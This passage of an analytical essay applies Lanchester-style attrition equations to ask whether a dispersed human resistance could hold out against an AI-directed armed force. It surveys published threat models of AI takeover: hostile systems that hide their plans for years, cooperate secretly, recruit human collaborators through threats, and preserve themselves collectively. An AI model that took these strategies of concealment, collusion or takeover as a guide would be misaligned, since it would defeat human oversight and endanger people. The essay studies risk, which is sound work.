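The study with the strongest design is Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin's, on American bombing in Vietnam. American planners used a computer score, rounded to a whole number, to help choose which hamlets to bomb. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold, which were nearly alike except that one group received more bombing. They found that the more heavily bombed hamlets later had more communist military and political activity.

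Lyall found the opposite in Chechnya. He matched villages shelled by Russian artillery between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that were not shelled, and compared insurgent attacks before and after the shelling. Attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others, and greater death or destruction in a village was not followed by more retaliation. Aqil Shah's interviews with people from North Waziristan, the part of Pakistan where American drones struck most often, also gave little support to the idea that the strikes drove recruitment.

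These results need not contradict each other. Shelling may make people angry and still reduce attacks, if residents flee or the guerrillas lose their supplies. The insurgents' actions also matter. In another model Kress describes, civilians favour the side that makes them feel safer, so a government with little support at first can benefit if the insurgents are very violent and often hit the wrong people. A recruitment curve that depends only on the government's violence leaves out this effect.

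In *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), a book excerpt published by Military Times, the political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton rejects the idea that governments win by treating civilians well. She argues that successful governments have made deals with rival elites and used force, including against civilians, to cut insurgents off from their resources. Her main cases are campaigns that governments won, so they show that a government can harm many civilians and still win, but not how often similar methods have failed.

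## Could a dispersed human resistance hold out against an AI-directed force?

The American army in Vietnam was constrained by voters at home, an ally it had to protect and its reluctance to lose soldiers. An AI system that turned against people might have none of these constraints. Suppose such a system, or several acting together, directs an armed force of machines, people who obey it, or both. Its opponents are scattered, badly armed and outnumbered, and they survive by staying hidden. In the mixed law, the AI-directed force replaces the regulars, R, and the resisters replace the guerrillas, G.

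Several writers have argued about whether people could survive or win such a conflict. None of the works below uses Lanchester's equations, so every calculation here with g, r or R* is a new application of the models. The values are invented because nobody has the data to estimate them.

### Why people might hold out

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND, where Schaffer had built his ambush model, began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched every nuclear weapon in the world. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

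The team decided that the hypothesis was only partly right. Extinction was possible, though very hard to bring about, and an AI system would need four things to cause it: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. Vermeer's argument is also about survival, which requires much less than resistance. People who survive in remote valleys but can never leave are not holding out against an AI-directed force.

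Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more military argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AI 2027 is a scenario published the same year. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AI systems secretly combine against humanity, kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and send drones after the few survivors. Buterin objects that only one side in this scenario benefits from advanced AI. If the strongest AI system can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can equip buildings with sensors and air filters. He wants individuals to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. He still expects such a war to be extremely dangerous.

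The mixed law expresses his argument simply. The break-even force, R* = √(2gG/r), depends on the ratio of the resisters' effectiveness, g, to that of the force hunting them, r. If AI made both sides a hundred times as effective, R* would not change.

But the resisters may have no such AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, points out that nobody in this ending ever learns how to make an AI system loyal to anyone. The systems people would ask for defences are the ones planning to attack them. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) also concedes that a messy war is more likely than the clean strike he described, but he still expects people to do badly in it.

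Part of the disagreement is about time. Kokotajlo thinks that loyal AI systems six months behind the hostile ones would probably lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that six months matters little if it takes years to build the physical equipment for a takeover. Lukas Finnveden added that several hostile systems might cooperate and divide the gains, so having many AI companies would help only if at least one of them had built a system that was actually loyal to humans.

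### Why Shulman expects insurgency to fail

Guerrillas with old weapons outlasted the United States in both Vietnam and Afghanistan. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection with Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, in the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman replied that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but could not suppress violence by individuals within the ethical, legal and reputational limits they accepted.

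Shulman thinks an AI system would be overwhelmingly strong at surveillance. Billions of phones already carry cameras and microphones, and an AI system that controlled a territory would have enough cheap labour to watch and listen to everyone in it. In his view, people would have to prevent a takeover much earlier, because no resistance could reverse it.

His account of the two wars overstates the role of restraint. In Vietnam, heavier American bombing tended to increase communist activity, and communist forces were hard to find and had help from abroad. His point about surveillance is stronger because it concerns r, the number guerrillas depend on most.

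Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI system would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. At 300 million, there would be one copy for every 27 people on Earth. These copies are not part of R, because software can't fire weapons by itself, but they could search for the resistance. Counterterrorism agencies have had backlogs of unanalysed reports, which a hundred million analysts would clear.

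Resisters could not count on mercy either. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that enemies limit a war by finding restraints that both can observe, such as sparing each other's cities. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or prisoners for humans to spare. Patel adds that conquerors have usually wanted to keep the population alive because its labour was much of what they were fighting for. An AI system with enough robots would not have that reason to keep people alive.

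### Hiding from a better search

Because R* varies as 1/√r, a search that is 100 times better reduces the force needed only tenfold. In the earlier town of 10,000 people, regulars with no intelligence needed 1,000 soldiers to match 100 hidden guerrillas. With a search 100 times better, they would need 100. To raise that number back to 1,000, the guerrillas would need 10,000 fighters, the town's entire population.

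Improving the search further would help less, since even a force that could see every guerrilla would need 71.

Shulman's estimate of what surveillance could achieve depends on people living among working phones and cameras, as they do in cities. Much of the world's land has few of either. Searching it requires building and moving sensors, so a hundred million analysts might have little to analyse. Shulman expects satellites and other sensors to find whoever is left, and they may, but that search would be slower and would use up machines.

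Soldiers in Ukraine have survived under almost constant drone observation by moving in twos and threes and seldom gathering. Resisters could do the same, but they would act less often. If careful hiding cuts r to a quarter but they also act only a quarter as often, g falls to a quarter too and R* doesn't change. They would be safer but no harder to defeat.

### An opponent with less to expose

Deitchman's regulars are vulnerable because they have to use the roads to patrol districts and protect the people who live there. An AI-directed force might protect only its own installations and watch everywhere else from the air. It would then give the resisters few targets, and g would be close to zero wherever they chose to hide.

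The AI-directed force could also be the hidden side. If its machines wait under cover while the resisters cross open ground, two machines could match 25 people, as in the two-man ambush.

An AI system might also be hidden at first in the sense that nobody would know who was attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which 50 participants, including current and former American officials, faced this problem. In the scenario, a cyberattack turned vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities against their users and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not learn until a week later that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

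The players could not settle on a response until they knew whom they were fighting. They wanted to prepare for war with China if it was responsible, but wanted its help if AI agents were. Many thought existing capabilities would be insufficient and asked for secure communications, backup systems and a plan for shutting down compromised machines. The exercises are evidence of how officials might react, but not of how likely such an attack is, since its success was a premise of the scenario.

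### How many places must it guard?

An army that has to cover N districts needs a force proportional to the square root of N. An AI system that depends on data centres, power stations, mines, factories and the transport between them has many sites to cover. If it could manage with 4 sites instead of 400, it would need only a tenth as many units against the same resisters. The defenders of a well-built site would also be better protected from fire.

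Karnofsky notes that if AI systems became openly hostile while most of their servers were in a few known places, governments could attack the servers or shut them down. He expects hostile systems to look for safer property first, with the help of human allies. The opportunity is therefore one for governments that still control their armies, and it may be gone before anyone needs to form a resistance.

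The square-root rule also assumes that a patrol under attack gets no help from its neighbours. Paul Scharre, who studies military autonomy, questioned a similar assumption in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He compared human soldiers to footballers, who could not keep track of a game with 100 players a side and 50 balls. A swarm of robots could, because every machine can adjust at once to what the others are doing. If nearby machines can join a fight quickly, a force spread over 100 districts may fight as though it were spread over 10, and would then need only about a third as many machines.

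Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report that militaries have rapidly developed and deployed AI in weapons and command systems in recent years. Scharre describes a possible tipping point when combat becomes too fast for people to take part in decisions. But that prediction is about war between armies. Hunting a few people through a forest is slow because they have to be found, and faster reactions do little to shorten the search.

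### An opponent that does not mind losses

Guerrillas have often won by making a war do more damage than their enemy would accept. An AI system might not have such a limit. Shulman points out that developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems in training, so the resulting goals may not include the survival of any one copy. In AI 2027, individual copies likewise don't care about being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself.

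A force's breakpoint, the share of losses at which it quits, could matter a lot. Eight guerrillas in 1,600 square feet of cover match 82 regulars if the regulars quit after losing 10 per cent and the guerrillas after losing half. If the regulars never quit, the same eight match only 36.

The effect is larger in a long war. With the same breakpoints, guerrillas who ambushed one patrol after another could withstand odds of 160 to one. Against a force that fights until its last machine is destroyed, they could withstand only 16 to one.

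An AI system with few machines would still have a practical reason to avoid losing them. If it relied on human soldiers, those soldiers would still have human breakpoints.

### When both sides can replace their losses

Deitchman's forces can only shrink. To let both sides recover, suppose that the AI-directed force gains ρ units a month from its factories, and that each resister brings in an average of ν new ones a month:

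R' = ρ − gG

G' = (ν − rR)G

The force stays the same size when the resisters disable units as fast as the factories make them, which happens when there are G = ρ/g resisters. The resistance stays the same size when the force has R = ν/r units. If ν is 0.01 a month and r is 0.00001 a month, this threshold is 1,000 units. With more units than that in the field, the resisters lose people faster than they recruit, however many resisters there are.

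If ρ is 10 units a month and g is 0.01, meaning that each resister disables one unit every 100 months, the balance is 1,000 units against 1,000 resisters. Each side then loses 10 a month and replaces 10.

This balance is unstable. If the force gets slightly larger, the number of resisters falls, so they disable fewer units and the force grows further. The reverse happens if the force gets slightly smaller. A small imbalance eventually grows at a rate of √(rρ) per month, or 1 per cent a month here, so it doubles about every six years. If the force starts with 1,100 units against 1,000 resisters, the resistance falls by half in about 23 years. If it starts with 900, the force is gone in about the same time.

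In Kress and Szechtman's model, a stalemate can be stable because extra soldiers anger people into joining the guerrillas. Here recruitment does not depend on how violent the force is, so nothing restores the stalemate once it is disturbed.

The equations also give the break-even force for any number of resisters. Dividing one by the other and integrating gives

νR − rR²/2 + gG − ρ ln G = constant

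Setting the constant to its value at the balance point leaves

R = ν/r ± √((2ρ/r)(x − 1 − ln x)), where x = gG/ρ

The sign is plus if there are more resisters than the balance number and minus if there are fewer. When replacement on both sides is negligible, the formula reduces to R*. With the values above, it gives:

| Resisters at the start | Break-even force without replacement | With replacement on both sides | With replacement and a search 100 times better |
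|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 378 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,783 | 88 |
| 4,000 | 2,828 | 2,797 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 4,472 | 4,660 | 376 |

Replacement makes good search far more valuable against a small resistance. Against 10,000 resisters, a search 100 times better cuts the force needed about twelvefold, close to the tenfold cut under the mixed law. Against 1,000 resisters, the same improvement cuts the force needed a hundredfold, because ν/r varies as 1/r rather than 1/√r. The zero in the first row means that the force could start with no units and still win, because 500 resisters could not destroy the factories' new units quickly enough.

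A resistance can also lose because it is too small, even if the force gets no better at searching. With the original r, a force that starts at zero still defeats a resistance of fewer than about 300 people. A few hundred hidden fighters may be very hard to find, but the force keeps growing while their numbers stay that low.

### How fast can factories replace machines?

The model's results depend heavily on ρ. In AI 2027, special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If only 1 in 100 of those robots hunted resisters, ρ would be 10,000. With g still at 0.01, a million resisters would be needed just to stop the force from growing.

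Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that car factories could switch to making robots, which use many of the same components, much as factories switched to making weapons in wartime. He said unskilled workers might do some of the construction, with an AI system coaching them through their phones. To support its growth rates, AI 2027 notes that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. It suggests that a fully robotic economy might double in about a year at first.

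These are forecasts, and manufacturing may move more slowly than its planners do. Robots can't be copied like software, so *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looks at how quickly production of comparable products has grown, how long factories take to build and whether suppliers could provide the parts. A shortage of one component can hold back a whole production line, even if the AI that designs the robots is brilliant.

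Production of small drones is further along than that of humanoid robots. Ukraine made well over a million small drones in 2024, or on the order of 100,000 a month. Most were cheap and single-use, and people built them, largely from imported parts. This output shows that a high ρ is possible for simple weapons, but not that any factory could sustain it without people.

If production does double every year, a longer war favours the factories. Five years after the balanced example, ρ would have risen from 10 to 320 a month, and holding the force steady would take 32,000 resisters. A resistance that grew by 1 per cent a month and lost nobody would have about 1,800. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in any bargain, because an agreement that suits both sides today may not suit the stronger one after its power has grown.

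### Dependence on human labour

An AI system that needs people to run its power stations and factories does not control its own production rate, ρ. Workers who stopped production by refusing to cooperate could help the resistance more than its fighters do. Without production, the break-even force against 1,000 resisters would rise from 1,000 units to ν/r + √(2gG/r), or about 2,400, and the force could not replace its losses.

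Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how long this dependence will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), they debate when AI systems could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is close, while Lee thinks it may never come. Their disagreements include how soon robots will manage ordinary physical work and how much of the knowledge that keeps factories running exists only in workers' heads.

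Shulman accepts that supply chains would limit an AI system at first. Rebuilding an industrial economy from a few isolated sites would take either a very large installation or technology far beyond today's. But a hostile system might wait. In AI 2027, it keeps its plans secret for years while people build its factories, and strikes only when it no longer needs people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly argues that after a loss of control, an AI system that nobody could remove would have no reason to hurry.

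So the resisters and the hostile system have their best opportunities at different times. People could do most while the system still depended on them, but at that stage many might not believe they had anything to resist.

### Collaborators

The models put all the people on one side, but in real conquests the local people have seldom been united. Shulman notes that most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people with grievances against it, who allied with a small Spanish force and were later subjugated themselves. He thinks an AI system could use threats, technology and promises to win over governments or factions in the same way. Rivalry between countries would help it, because each might fear that another would accept the offer first.

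People could also end up on opposite sides without any such offer. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes one scenario in which employees of robotics companies become more loyal to their employers than to their countries. The companies and the governments go to war, with people fighting on both sides, and almost everyone dies.

Collaborators would change three terms in the equations. They would add to R by fighting, raise r by informing on their neighbours, and lower ν by leaving fewer people to recruit. If collaboration doubled r and halved ν, the threshold would fall from 1,000 units to 250, before counting any collaborators who fought.

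An AI system could win over only so many people. Shulman himself says that propaganda is not a magic weapon and that people resist persuasion. AI 2027 doesn't assume that AI could talk anyone into anything, and its systems gain power through ordinary lobbying and useful advice. Cruelty towards civilians might also drive people into the resistance, as it has in some insurgencies. But the Aztecs' enemies already hated the empire without being tricked into it, and a hostile AI system would also have many existing hatreds to exploit.

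### Harm that involves no battle

In an attrition model, people die only from enemy fire. Real resisters could also die from a lack of food, clean water or medicine, and an opponent could deprive them of all three without looking for them.

Critch and Tsimerman imagine this happening without any intent to kill. In their scenario, robots gradually take over the economy and then politics, until it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food on it. The machines quickly kill the people who protest violently, and most of the others starve.

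Let δ be the share of resisters who die each month from hunger, disease and exposure. The second equation becomes G' = (ν − δ − rR)G, and the threshold becomes (ν − δ)/r. With ν at 0.01, a δ of 0.005 cuts the threshold from 1,000 units to 500. A δ of 0.01 cuts it to zero, so any opposing force makes the resistance shrink. If δ is higher than 0.01, the resistance dies out even with no force opposing it.

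A pandemic would change the starting numbers instead. If Vermeer's 800,000 survivors all became resisters, and each disabled one machine every 100 months, together they would disable 8,000 a month. The factories in AI 2027 would replace those in less than six hours.
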